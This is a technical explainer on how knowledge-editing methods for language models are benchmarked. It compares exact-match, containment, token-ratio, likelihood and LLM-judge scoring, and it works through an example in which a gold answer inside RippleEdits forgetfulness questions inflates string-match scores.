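# Exact-match and LLM-judge scoring of factual recall, and how their disagreement affects knowledge-editing results

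## Editing a fact in a language model and testing the result

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model says about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. A model learns from text collected up to some date, so some of what it learned becomes outdated, and some was wrong to begin with. Retraining from scratch to update one fact, such as the name of a country's prime minister, is expensive. An editing method is meant to change that fact and leave the model's other knowledge intact.

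Researchers test an edit by asking the edited model questions and scoring its answers. Some use a rule that compares strings of text, usually called "exact match". Others have a second language model judge the answers. The two kinds of score can differ considerably on the same answers, so a ranking of editing methods may depend partly on which scorer is used.

### What an edit changes

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit as a pair of triples with the same subject *s* and relation *r* but different objects, written (*s*, *r*, *o* → *o*\*), where *o*\* is the new object. For example, an edit could replace Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak.

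An edit doesn't always replace the object of a fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the RippleEdits benchmark, includes an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe, a member of parliament, a sibling of the musician Prince. The claim is false, as many test edits are. Because a person can have several siblings, the edit adds Carminowe to a set that already holds Prince's sister, Tyka Nelson, without overwriting anything. Cohen and colleagues call this an injection and reserve the word "modification" for an edit that overwrites a fact the model already had.

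One question can have several right answers. The gold answer is whatever the benchmark counts as correct, and it is often a list that includes aliases, such as "UK" and "Britain" for "United Kingdom".

### How the methods work

The simplest method is fine-tuning, or training the model a little more on the new fact. Variants differ in which weights they update and which text they train on. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes FT-M, which trains only on the target answer, not on the prompt before it. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict each next word of the sentence that states the fact.

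Locate-then-edit methods first look for where the network stores a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". Restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token (a token is a word or part of one) had a strong effect. Their editor, ROME, treats the weight matrix *W* of one module in those layers as a lookup table. The key *k*\* represents the subject, and ROME searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model produce the new answer. It then computes a new matrix *Ŵ* that satisfies *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* while changing the other stored pairs as little as possible. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and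 inserts many facts at once. AlphaEdit adds a constraint that keeps the update away from directions on which other stored facts depend.

A hypernetwork is a second network that learns to produce the weight changes. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, built an early one. MEND, the method of *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), is quick because it turns the raw gradient that fine-tuning would use into a more targeted update in one step. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the MEMIT paper, MEND made 10,000 edits to the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J in about 98 seconds, while ROME, which handles one fact at a time, took more than twelve hours. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, kept MEND's basic design but trained the hypernetwork to make the edited model answer questions that follow from the edit instead of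 rewordings of it.

GRACE and WISE leave the pretrained weights unchanged and store edits in an added memory. GRACE uses a codebook that corrects the model's internal states. WISE uses a side memory and a router that sends each query to either that memory or the original weights.

The simplest option leaves the model unchanged. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact before each question, introduced by the words "Imagine that", and this baseline got the best overall results in their tests. A prompt can hold only a limited number of facts, so *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) also tests a version that retrieves the four stored edits closest to the question.

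### What the questions test

Efficacy is success on questions whose answer should change. The simplest is the edited statement itself, "The siblings of Prince are", for which Nicholas Carminowe is now a correct answer. Some papers, including those of Pohl and Yang and their colleagues, call success on this question reliability. Generalisation is success on a paraphrase, such as "Who are Prince's brothers and sisters?" Specificity, or locality, is success on questions whose answer should stay the same. For example, the mother of Prince is still Mattie Shaw. A propagation question has an answer that follows from the edited fact together with other facts. For example, when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings, the model should now output "Members of Parliament".

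Editing methods have had the most trouble with propagation. When Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, the model recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but correctly answered 7.4% of the questions that required it to combine those facts with others. Before editing, it had correctly answered 40.5% of the same questions, scored against the original facts.

Liu and colleagues wrote out the Prince example for each of the six question types in RippleEdits. They also counted how many of the 5,223 questions in their test set are verbatim questions, meaning that a gold answer appears word for word in the text of the edit.

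| Question type | Question after the edit | Gold answers | Verbatim share of type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The siblings of Nicholas Carminowe are | Prince; John Carminowe | 55.2% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of the siblings of Prince are | Members of Parliament; Singer | 11.7% |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are | Nicholas Carminowe; Tyka Nelson | 100% |
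| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson are | Nicholas Carminowe; Tyka Nelson | 100% |
| Forgetfulness | The siblings of Prince are | Nicholas Carminowe; Tyka Nelson | 81.9% |
| Relation specificity | The mother of Prince is | Mattie Shaw | 3.2% |

Logical generalisation applies a rule of the relation, so if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's. Compositionality I follows the edited fact to the new object and tests another fact about that object. Compositionality II identifies Prince indirectly, here through the record label he founded. Subject aliasing changes only the name used for Prince, and relation specificity tests a relation that the edit should not change.

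Forgetfulness, which Cohen and colleagues call preservation, applies to relations that can have several objects. It tests whether the model still recalls an existing object, Tyka Nelson, after an edit adds a new one, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark's template excludes the new object by name ("which is not Nicholas Carminowe"), so the question can contain a name that is also on the list of gold answers, which causes errors under some scoring rules.

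Liu and colleagues count the first four types as efficacy and the last two as specificity. They also report verbatim questions separately, because a model can get those right by copying from the edit. Continued pretraining of all the weights of a one-billion-parameter Llama model raised its LLM-judge score on verbatim efficacy questions from 11.6 to 76.0, but its score on the remaining efficacy questions fell from 9.2 to 7.8.

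### Where the questions and gold answers come from

Five benchmarks recur in this literature. The oldest, zsRE, was originally designed for relation extraction rather than editing. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) extracted relations from text by asking reading questions about it. Crowd workers wrote question templates with a slot for the subject, and 1,192 templates covering 120 relations passed a check. The answers came from Wikidata, a public database of triples, through a dataset that pairs it with Wikipedia articles.

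Editing researchers later reused the zsRE questions. Each item in the editing version contains a question with its target answer, a paraphrase of the question, and an unrelated question. According to *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025), the paraphrases come from back-translation (into another language and back), and the alternative targets come from a language model's top predictions. In one item that Pohl and colleagues print, the edit question is which company built the USS Leedstown, the target is Bethlehem Steel, and the unrelated question is about the age of a soap-opera actress. The usual score on zsRE is the share of target tokens to which the model gives the highest probability.

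Questions so remote from the edited fact are a weak test of whether an edit damages other knowledge. Meng and colleagues found specificity on zsRE between 23.2 and 24.9 for every editing method they tried, and the unedited model scored 24.2. Unedited models also tend to assign high probability to the target answers already, so success after an edit may owe little to the edit.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder on both counts. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true object with a false one to which the model assigns a low probability. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the records as drawn from Wikidata and ParaRel, an existing set of paraphrased prompts. A record might change the composer Leonardo Balada's workplace from Pittsburgh to Paris. It includes two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for whom the old object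 is true, such as Carlo Rovelli, who worked in Pittsburgh. The original score requires no written answer. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, and a neighbourhood prompt succeeds if the old object remains more probable.

MQuAKE and RippleEdits both test facts that follow from an edit. Each MQuAKE item contains one or more edits, the chain of facts before and after them, the old and new final answers, and three wordings of a question that requires following the whole chain. One item changes the creator of WALL-E to James Watt and moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, the model should now answer Beijing instead of Emeryville. Zhong and colleagues sampled the chains from Wikidata, discarded those with any fact that GPT-J could not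 recall, and had ChatGPT write the questions. The benchmark has 9,218 items with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes between the 2021 and 2023 versions of Wikidata.

MQuAKE's original scoring formula counts an item as correct if the model's output equals the gold answer for any of the three wordings of the question. Pohl and colleagues describe a looser rule, under which the model generates a fixed number of tokens and the item is correct if that text contains any alias of the answer. So two papers may define accuracy differently even when they use the same benchmark.

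Cohen and colleagues also built RippleEdits from Wikidata, using handwritten templates and logical rules for 54 relations. Some edits are true facts that had only recently been added to Wikidata. Others substitute a false object from the same relation, such as another city for a country's capital. Cohen and colleagues applied the rules to the edited facts to get the gold answers. A manual check of 200 questions found all of them semantically sound and 98.5% grammatical. In the original scoring, the model generates up to 20 tokens and succeeds if they include any alias of a gold answer. Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer before the edit, so different models were tested on different questions. Liu and colleagues dropped this filter.

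QAEdit, the newest of the five, again tests plain recall, but with more natural questions. Yang and colleagues took 19,249 questions and answers from three ordinary question-answering datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They used GPT-4 to mark the subject of each question and write a paraphrase, and took the unrelated questions from zsRE. A typical item is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the gold answer Horacio Coppola. They tested each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing. Their main scorer was an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which compares the model's answer with the gold answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

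The older benchmarks are still in use. *MetaKE* (2026) uses zsRE and CounterFact, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) still defines success on zsRE by the model's top prediction. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses MQuAKE and reports separate accuracies for the edited fact, the unedited fact and the question that combines them.

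### From an answer to a 0 or a 1

The original zsRE and CounterFact scores are computed directly from the model's probabilities, so no text has to be interpreted. When the model writes freely, its answer has to be converted to a score of 0 or 1. If the edited model is asked for the professions of Prince's siblings and writes "one of them sat in the House of Commons", the answer is right, but a search for "Members of Parliament" will miss it. If it is asked for the siblings of Nicholas Carminowe and writes "unknown, though he served under the Black Prince", a search for "Prince" will find a match even though the answer is wrong. An LLM judge might score both answers correctly, but it will make other mistakes. Liu and colleagues scored their RippleEdits answers both ways, using a substring search that they call exact match and GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

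## The scoring rules that are called exact match

In recent papers on knowledge editing, "exact match" can mean several computations. Some papers require the model's whole answer to equal the gold answer. Others search for the gold answer anywhere in the model's output, or count how many of its tokens the model reproduces. Tables of results often also include a comparison of two probabilities, which involves no string matching.

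The rules can score the same answer differently. Suppose a researcher edits a model to say that Keir Starmer is prime minister of the UK, then asks it, "What political party is the prime minister of the UK associated with?", a question that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate propagation. Suppose also that the gold answers are "Labour Party" and "Labour", and that the edited model writes (in this invented case) "He belongs to the Conservative Party, which replaced Labour in 2010". The answer is wrong, but it contains the gold answer "Labour".

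In the formulas below, *q* is the question, *â* is the text the model writes and *A* is the set of gold answers. *N* is normalisation, any clean-up of both texts before comparison, such as lower-casing.

### Comparing the whole answer

Strict exact match gives 1 only if the whole output equals a gold answer:

strict = 1 if *N*(*â*) = *N*(*a*) for some *a* in *A*, otherwise 0

Exact match is standard in extractive question answering, where the model copies its answer from a given passage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual normalisation as lower-casing and removing articles and punctuation, and rates exact match's agreement with human judgement on this task as very high. An edited model has no passage to copy from, so it can word a correct answer in many ways.

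The usual companion to strict exact match is F1, which gives credit for shared words. If *P* is the set of words in the output and *G* the set in the gold answer, then

F1 = 2 |*P* ∩ *G*| / (|*P*| + |*G*|)

When a question has several gold answers, the evaluator takes the highest F1. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) report both F1 and exact match in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. When they used ROME to edit MQuAKE facts into GPT-2 medium and asked about those facts directly, F1 was 4.21 and exact match was 0.0. Some answers shared words with the gold answers, but none matched one exactly.

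### Searching for the answer

Containment match gives 1 if a gold answer occurs as a substring of the output:

containment = 1 if *N*(*a*) is a substring of *N*(*â*) for some *a* in *A*, otherwise 0

This is the usual rule for MQuAKE and RippleEdits as Pohl and colleagues describe them. Liu and colleagues search a longer text, the question joined to the answer:

joined containment = 1 if *N*(*a*) is a substring of *N*([*q*; *â*]) for some *a* in *A*, otherwise 0

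A gold answer in the question therefore earns credit whatever the model writes.

For the same outputs and normalisation, the strict exact-match score is never higher than the containment score, which is never higher than the joined containment score. This is because an output that equals a gold answer also contains it, and if the output contains it, so does the joined text.

### Counting tokens, with and without teacher forcing

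The token match ratio gives partial credit. If the gold answer consists of *m* tokens *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ, and the model's predictions are *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₘ, the score is the share of positions at which they agree:

match ratio = (1/*m*) Σₜ 1[*ŷ*ₜ = *y*ₜ]

Here 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The predictions can come from two procedures. *HoReN* (2026), which presents an editor that stores its edits in an added memory, uses autoregressive decoding. At each step the model picks the most probable token given the question and its own earlier tokens:

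*ŷ*ₜ = the *v* that maximises *p*(*v* | *q*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₜ₋₁)

Decoding stops after exactly *m* tokens, so anything the model would have written next has no effect on the score.

The other procedure is teacher forcing, which began as a training technique. The evaluator appends the gold answer to the question, runs the model once over the combined text, and reads off its most probable token at each position of the answer. Each prediction now follows the gold tokens, not the model's own:

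*ŷ*ₜ = the *v* that maximises *p*(*v* | *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, use the answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to illustrate the problem. Suppose the model would have named a different university. It gets the first token wrong, but the evaluator then supplies "Massachusetts", which makes "Institute of Technology" the obvious continuation whatever the question was. If each word is one token, the model scores 3/4 for an answer it would not have written.

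Teacher forcing changes less than one might expect, though. The first prediction depends only on the question in both procedures. As long as the model makes no mistake, its own tokens are the gold tokens, so the next prediction is the same too. The first mistake therefore falls at the same position either way, and only the tokens after it can differ. Two things follow for a fixed prompt and greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token). If the gold answer is a single token, teacher forcing has no effect. And if the evaluator gives 1 only when every token is right, it has no effect either:

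all-token score = 1 if *ŷ*ₜ = *y*ₜ for every *t*, otherwise 0

So the inflation comes only from partial credit on answers of two or more tokens, and how much it can raise a score depends on how many such answers the benchmark has. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning edits that disturb other answers less, counts 2,313 multi-token targets in a sample of 3,000 from zsRE (77.1%) but only 40 in 3,000 from CounterFact (1.3%). On the multi-token zsRE targets, its edited Llama 3 model got nearly every token right, so its teacher-forced match ratio (99.85) and all-token score (99.61) could hardly differ.

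For specificity, both *HoReN* and *KLOD* compare the edited model's tokens with those of the unedited model instead of with the gold answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the edit therefore gets a perfect score, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure change.

### Comparing two probabilities

As a formula, the CounterFact score for a question whose answer should change is

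likelihood score = 1 if *P*(*o*\* | *q*) > *P*(*o* | *q*), otherwise 0

where *o* is the old object and *o*\* the new one. For a neighbourhood prompt the inequality is the other way round. The probability of either object is the product of its token probabilities:

*P*(*o* | *q*) = Πₜ *p*(*o*ₜ | *q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁)

The evaluator feeds in each object's own tokens, so this is also a form of teacher forcing.

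Papers also differ on whether they score an object by the product of its token probabilities or by a per-token average. Unlike the average, the product penalises long answers, because each extra token multiplies it by another number below 1. Suppose the old object is one token with probability 0.30 and the new object is two tokens with probabilities 0.40 and 0.70. The edit fails under the product, which is 0.28 for the new object, but succeeds under the geometric mean per token, which is 0.53. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe the average in their main text and the product in their appendix. The choice should seldom matter on CounterFact, because few of its new objects have more than one token.

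Moteu Ngoli and colleagues count an edit as successful if the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the *unedited* model gave the old object. If the unedited model gave the old object a probability of 0.9, the new object's probability must exceed 0.9 in the edited model, even if the edit reduced the old object's probability to nearly zero.

### Settings that change the score but not the model

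Under the strict rule, "The Labour Party." equals "Labour Party" only after normalisation, in which the evaluator removes the article and the full stop. Not every definition includes this step. The formula in *PiCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, is plain equality with any accepted answer. Under strict matching, normalisation mostly prevents right answers from being marked wrong, but under containment it can also create false matches. For example, after lowercasing, a sentence about labour law would match "labour", and "ukraine" would match the alias "uk".

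**Aliases.** *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, counts an answer on TriviaQA or NQ-Open as correct if it matches any accepted string. In the example, the alias "Labour" lets the strict rule accept the correct answer "Labour". But it also makes containment accept the sentence about the Conservatives, which would correctly score 0 if "Labour Party" were the only gold answer. When one gold answer is a substring of another, containment depends only on the shorter one, which is usually easier to match by accident.

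**Output length.** "Labour" is the ninth word of the sentence, so under containment scoring an evaluator records a failure if they stop the model after eight words and a success if they stop it after nine. Generating more text can raise a containment score but never lower it, because later text can't undo a match. Under strict matching, a right answer fails as soon as the model adds a remark to it. Pohl and colleagues call generation length a critical hyperparameter for containment. They generated 20 tokens in their main comparison, and Liu and colleagues set the same maximum.

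### One answer under every rule

The table applies each rule to the invented sentence, a short wrong answer and a right answer. Words count as tokens, and each score is the best over the two gold answers. Strict matching, containment and F1 lower-case the text and remove punctuation and articles. The match ratio uses raw tokens, as usual, except that the full stop is left out.

| Rule | "He belongs to the Conservative Party, which replaced Labour in 2010" | "Conservative Party" | "The Labour Party." |
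|---|---|---|---|
| Strict exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Containment in the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Containment in question and answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Match ratio, autoregressive | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Match ratio, teacher-forced | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Likelihood comparison | not fixed by the text | not fixed by the text | not fixed by the text |
| What a judge should decide | wrong | wrong | right |

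The autoregressive match ratio scores the wrong answer above the right one. "Conservative Party" earns 1/2 because its second word matches the second word of "Labour Party". The right answer earns 0 because it begins with "The", which shifts every word one place, so the evaluator compares "The Labour" with "Labour Party" and finds no match at either position.

The scores in the teacher-forced row depend on an assumption, because teacher forcing never uses the text the model writes. All three outputs start with a word other than "Labour", so each model's first prediction is wrong. If each model's most probable word after "Labour" is "Party", the second prediction is right, and all three models score 1/2, including the one that answers correctly.

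The likelihood comparison doesn't use the written text either. It would compare the model's probabilities for "Labour Party" and "Conservative Party", which can't be determined from the output. A model that answers "Conservative Party" will probably fail, but a model that opens with "He" could pass or fail.

### What recent papers mean by the name

Liu and colleagues (2025) use "Exact Match" for joined containment, the most lenient of the three string searches. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues (2026) use it for the strictest, equality of the whole answer after normalisation. Both papers test whether edits propagate, but their exact-match columns measure different quantities.

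*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports two columns, "Exact Match w/ TF" and "Exact Match w/o TF", where TF is teacher forcing. The formula in its appendix scores each question 0 or 1, and the dataset has 1,000 items, so an average score must be a multiple of 0.1%. The column without teacher forcing fits this, with 18.10 for the unedited model, but the column with teacher forcing gives 45.74 for the same model, which is not a multiple of 0.1%. The most likely explanation is that the teacher-forcing column holds token match ratios, in which case the two columns differ in the unit of scoring as well as in the decoding.

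*HoReN* calls its autoregressive match ratio "token-level exact match". *KLOD* uses the teacher-forced ratio but states that the ratio is not answer-level exact match. It follows the protocol of EasyEdit, a widely used software library for knowledge editing. Yang and colleagues describe the same combination of teacher forcing, output cut to the length of the gold answer, and a match ratio as the usual practice in editing research, and found that it inflates results.

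### What each rule can detect

Under the strict rule, a score of 1 is strong evidence that the model gave the gold answer, but a score of 0 is weak evidence that it didn't. To measure how weak, Liu, Xu and colleagues asked an unedited eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 2,000 specificity questions from each of two datasets. GPT-5 nano judged whether each response agreed with the gold answer, and the researchers then applied the standard scores separately to the responses that agreed and those that didn't. Their whole-answer score gives 1 if the model produces exactly the gold tokens.

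| GPT-5 nano's decision | zsRE: whole answer | zsRE: teacher-forced ratio | CounterFact: whole answer | CounterFact: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with gold answer | 0.5 | 40.6 | 35.7 | 97.6 |
| Does not agree | 0.0 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 81.2 |

On zsRE, the whole-answer score missed almost every response that the judge accepted. The teacher-forced ratio hardly separated the two groups, at 40.6 for responses the judge accepted and 37.6 for those it rejected. The likelihood comparison did somewhat better on CounterFact but still passed 81.2% of the questions on which the model's response disagreed with the gold answer. The judge used to form the groups also makes mistakes, but they would have to be very common to explain why the two teacher-forced ratios are so close.

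The likelihood comparison is lenient because it covers only two answers. If a model gave the new object a probability of 0.02, the old one 0.01 and some third answer 0.9, the edit would count as a success even though the model would most likely write the third answer. Comparing only two answers also hides damage to other facts. After Liu, Xu and colleagues edited the Llama model with MEMIT, its likelihood score on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts fell only from 89.3 to 87.7, but the model's most probable next token stayed the same on just 76.8% of those prompts.

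Containment establishes only that a string is present, not whether the model asserts the gold answer, denies it or mentions it in passing.

All of these rules miss failures that appear only when the researcher asks a different question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods they tested collapsed on such negated prompts, on all four datasets, and all did much worse when the model was asked whether the edited statement was true or false. Gu and colleagues found a similar gap with multiple-choice questions. After editing with a method called UltraEdit, their Llama model wrote the new answer exactly on 58.5% of questions, but when given a choice between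 the old and new answers, it chose the new one 37.3% of the time, compared with 33.7% before editing.

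## When the question already contains a gold answer

Joined containment searches both the question and the model's reply for a gold answer, so if the question already contains one, any reply gets credit. Suppose the gold answers are Nicholas Carminowe and Tyka Nelson, and the question asks for a sibling of Prince "which is not Nicholas Carminowe". The model scores 1 whether it replies "Tyka Nelson", "Michael Jackson" or nothing.

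Liu and colleagues used this rule alongside an LLM judge to test PropMEND, and the two scores differed by about 40 points on one type of question.

### The forgetfulness scores

They started from a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it lightly on TriviaQA so that it would give short answers. They then made 500 test edits, each on its own, and asked the edited models 5,223 questions. Of these, 282 were forgetfulness questions, which test whether an existing object survives when an edit adds a new one. Despite the name, a high score means the model has not forgotten. They scored each answer both by joined containment and with the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which received the question, the model's answer and one gold answer at a time.

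The test covered ten systems and six question types. On the five types other than forgetfulness, joined containment and the judge's score differed by less than seven points in 47 of 50 comparisons, and never by more than 14.2. On forgetfulness, joined containment was 38 to 44 points higher than the judge's score for every system. The unedited model got 51.1 by joined containment and 10.4 from the judge. After continued pretraining of all the weights, the scores were 47.5 and 3.3. PropMEND got 65.6 and 27.3.

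The two scores lead to very different conclusions about continued pretraining. By joined containment, the unedited model could name an existing object about half the time, and training on the new fact barely lowered that rate. By the judge's score, the unedited model was already poor at these questions, and training cut its score by two thirds.

Liu and colleagues noticed that the scores "strongly disagree" and spot-checked the answers. They found that joined containment was high because one of the gold answers was a substring of the question. They don't report how many questions they checked or how many had the problem, but one can work out a limit from the scores.

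### How much of the score comes from the question

The estimate below is an inference from the published scores. Liu and colleagues don't give one themselves.

Let *h* be the share of questions that contain a gold answer. All of these score 1. On the rest, let *p* be the share of questions on which the model's own answer produces a match. The overall score is then

*S* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*p*

Since *p* can't be negative, *S* can't fall below *h*. Every system answered the same 282 questions, so *h* is the same for all of them, and the lowest score any system got is an upper bound on *h*. That score was 47.5%, or 134 questions.

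Continued pretraining of all the weights and two versions of MEND all got exactly this score. If fewer than 134 questions contained a gold answer, all three systems would have had to make up the difference with the same number of matches in their own answers. It seems more likely that none of them had any matches of their own and that *h* is 47.5% or very close to it. Anyone with the data could settle this by running the scorer on 282 empty answers, since the result would be *h*.

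Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*S* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

The table applies this to all ten systems, with *h* at its upper bound. The "three layers" versions change only layers 10 to 12 of the model. The two versions of MEMIT differ in the text they use to estimate what the edited layers already store.

| System | Joined containment | Questions matched | Estimated *p* (%) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
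| Unedited model | 51.1 | 144 | 6.8 | 10.4 |
| New fact placed before the question | 52.5 | 148 | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| Continued pretraining, all weights | 47.5 | 134 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Continued pretraining, three layers | 48.6 | 137 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| MEMIT, Wikipedia text | 49.6 | 140 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| MEMIT, RippleEdits text | 48.9 | 138 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| MEND, original settings | 47.5 | 134 | 0 | 8.4 |
| MEND, three layers | 47.5 | 134 | 0 | 8.1 |
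| PropMEND, three layers | 59.9 | 169 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| PropMEND | 65.6 | 185 | 34.5 | 27.3 |

Removing the floor shrinks the gap between the string-search and judge scores from 41 points to about 4 for the unedited model, and from 38 to about 7 for PropMEND.

The last two columns shouldn't match exactly even if both scorers were perfect, because the estimate of *p* covers only the 148 questions without a gold answer in them, while the judge's score covers all 282. The judge also seems to have given partial credit, since 10.4% of 282 isn't a whole number of questions. If *h* is below its upper bound, every *p* in the table is too low. With *h* at 40%, the unedited model would have a *p* of 18.4% and PropMEND 42.7%. Both are further from the judge's scores than the figures in the table, which is a weak reason to think *h* is near the bound.

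The formula also gives the amount by which the floor inflates a score:

*S* − *p* = *h*(1 − *p*)

Less accurate models therefore gain more. With *h* at 47.5%, a model that never produces a gold answer gains 47.5 points, PropMEND gains about 31, and one that is right 90% of the time would gain fewer than 5. The one-billion-parameter model recalls few of these facts, and about 93% of its matches (134 of 144) would come from the questions.

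Differences between systems shrink as well. For two systems with the same questions,

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (1 − *h*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Here 1 − *h* is about 0.52, so joined containment shows only about half of any real difference. Continued pretraining of all the weights lowered the joined-containment score by 3.6 points. Dividing by 0.52 gives a loss of roughly 7 points, close to the judge's 7.1. The floor can't change the order of the systems by itself, because *S* always rises with *p*, but it can make a large relative loss look trivial. Relative to its starting value, the joined-containment score fell by 7% after this edit, while the judge score fell by 68%.

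Comparing with the unedited model is therefore only a partial remedy. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, recommend this comparison for specificity scores based on generated text, because these scores also depend on what the model knew before the edit. One of their models, LLaDA, had a specificity of only 0.19 on CounterFact after editing, but it was already at 0.18 before, so the edit did not cause the low score. Under joined containment, subtracting the earlier score removes *h*, but the measured change is still about half its real size.

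In Liu and colleagues' other question types, the share of questions that contain a gold answer can likewise be no higher than the lowest joined-containment score of any system. That score was 4.4% on compositionality II, 4.6% on subject aliasing, 12.1% on compositionality I, 13.0% on logical generalisation and 19.9% on relation specificity. The real shares may be much lower, since some matches must come from the models' own answers.

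### Why the average hides the problem

A paper that reports one specificity score would combine forgetfulness with relation specificity, which has seven times as many questions (1,982). The pooled figures in the next table weight each type by its number of questions. They are calculated from Liu and colleagues' scores and counts and don't appear in their paper. Each cell gives the joined containment score first and the judge's score second.

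| Model | Relation specificity | Forgetfulness | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.9 / 29.0 | 51.1 / 10.4 | 28.2 / 26.7 |
| Continued pretraining, all weights | 19.9 / 17.8 | 47.5 / 3.3 | 23.3 / 16.0 |
| PropMEND | 35.7 / 35.6 | 65.6 / 27.3 | 39.4 / 34.6 |

For the unedited model, the pooled scores differ by only 1.5 points because two larger disagreements between the scorers mostly cancel. Forgetfulness raises the joined-containment average by about 5.1 points relative to the judge's. Relation specificity lowers it by about 3.6, because the judge accepts more answers there than the string search does.

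The cancellation no longer holds after the edit. Continued pretraining lowers the pooled score by 4.8 points under joined containment and by 10.7 under the judge, so the string search detects less than half of the damage.

The floor does not account for most of that shortfall, however. The two measures of damage differ by 5.9 points, and about 5.4 of those come from relation specificity, where joined containment fell by 5.0 points and the judge's score by 11.2. Forgetfulness is only 12% of the pool. Accidental matches in the model's own text are one possible cause of the rest of the shortfall, and removing the question from the search would not prevent them.

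### How the benchmark words these questions

Cohen and colleagues write one forgetfulness question per edit, such as "The award received by <e> which is not <o\*> is", where *e* is the subject and *o*\* the new object. The exclusion makes sense because, after an edit that adds an award, a model that repeats the new award hasn't shown that it remembers the old ones. But the wording puts the new object into every question that follows the template.

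Whether this earns credit depends on the list of gold answers. Cohen and colleagues describe the targets as the objects the subject had before the edit, which would exclude the new object. But in the Prince example, the list includes Carminowe, the new sibling. The new object can't be on every list. If it were, and every question named it, *h* would be 100%, but the scores show that *h* is at most 47.5%.

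The question can also contain a gold answer when the new object isn't on the list of gold answers, because objects of the same relation often share words. Suppose an edit adds the Grammy Award for Best New Artist to a singer who already had another Grammy, and the gold answers include "Grammy Award" as an alias for the older prize. The question has to name the new award to exclude it, so it also contains the alias.

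A faulty list could mislead a judge too. If the reference and the model's answer are both "Nicholas Carminowe", the judge may accept the answer even though the question rules it out. This probably didn't happen often. After continued pretraining of all the weights, the model scored 97.0 by joined containment on subject aliasing, where the new object is always a right answer. It must have had a strong tendency to repeat that object, and probably did so on many forgetfulness questions as well, but the judge gave it only 3.3 there. Either the new object was seldom the reference, or GPT-4o-mini rejected it because the question excluded it.

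### Whether other scorers have the same floor

Liu and colleagues say that their exact match follows the original benchmark. Cohen and colleagues count a success if an alias of a target "appears in the text", which could mean the generated text alone or the prompt with its continuation. Software for running language models often returns the prompt and continuation as a single string, so the scorer searches both unless the programmer removes the prompt.

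If the original scorer does include the prompt, the floor would be much higher, because the benchmark keeps only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. Under joined containment, a question that contains a gold answer always passes this filter and always counts as a success after the edit. The filter would keep 144 of Liu and colleagues' 282 questions, the ones that the unedited model matched. If 134 of those contain a gold answer, every edit would score at least 93%, even one that made the model output only gibberish.

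*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that preservation is labelled "forgetfulness" in the released RippleEdits data. The published scores for it are mixed. Cohen and colleagues found that GPT-2 edited with MEMIT scored 100 when the edits concerned popular subjects and 20.0 when they concerned randomly sampled facts. The 20.0 means that at most a fifth of the questions in that group had a gold answer in the searched text. The 100 is harder to interpret, because a model would get that score if it preserved every fact, but also if every question contained a gold answer.

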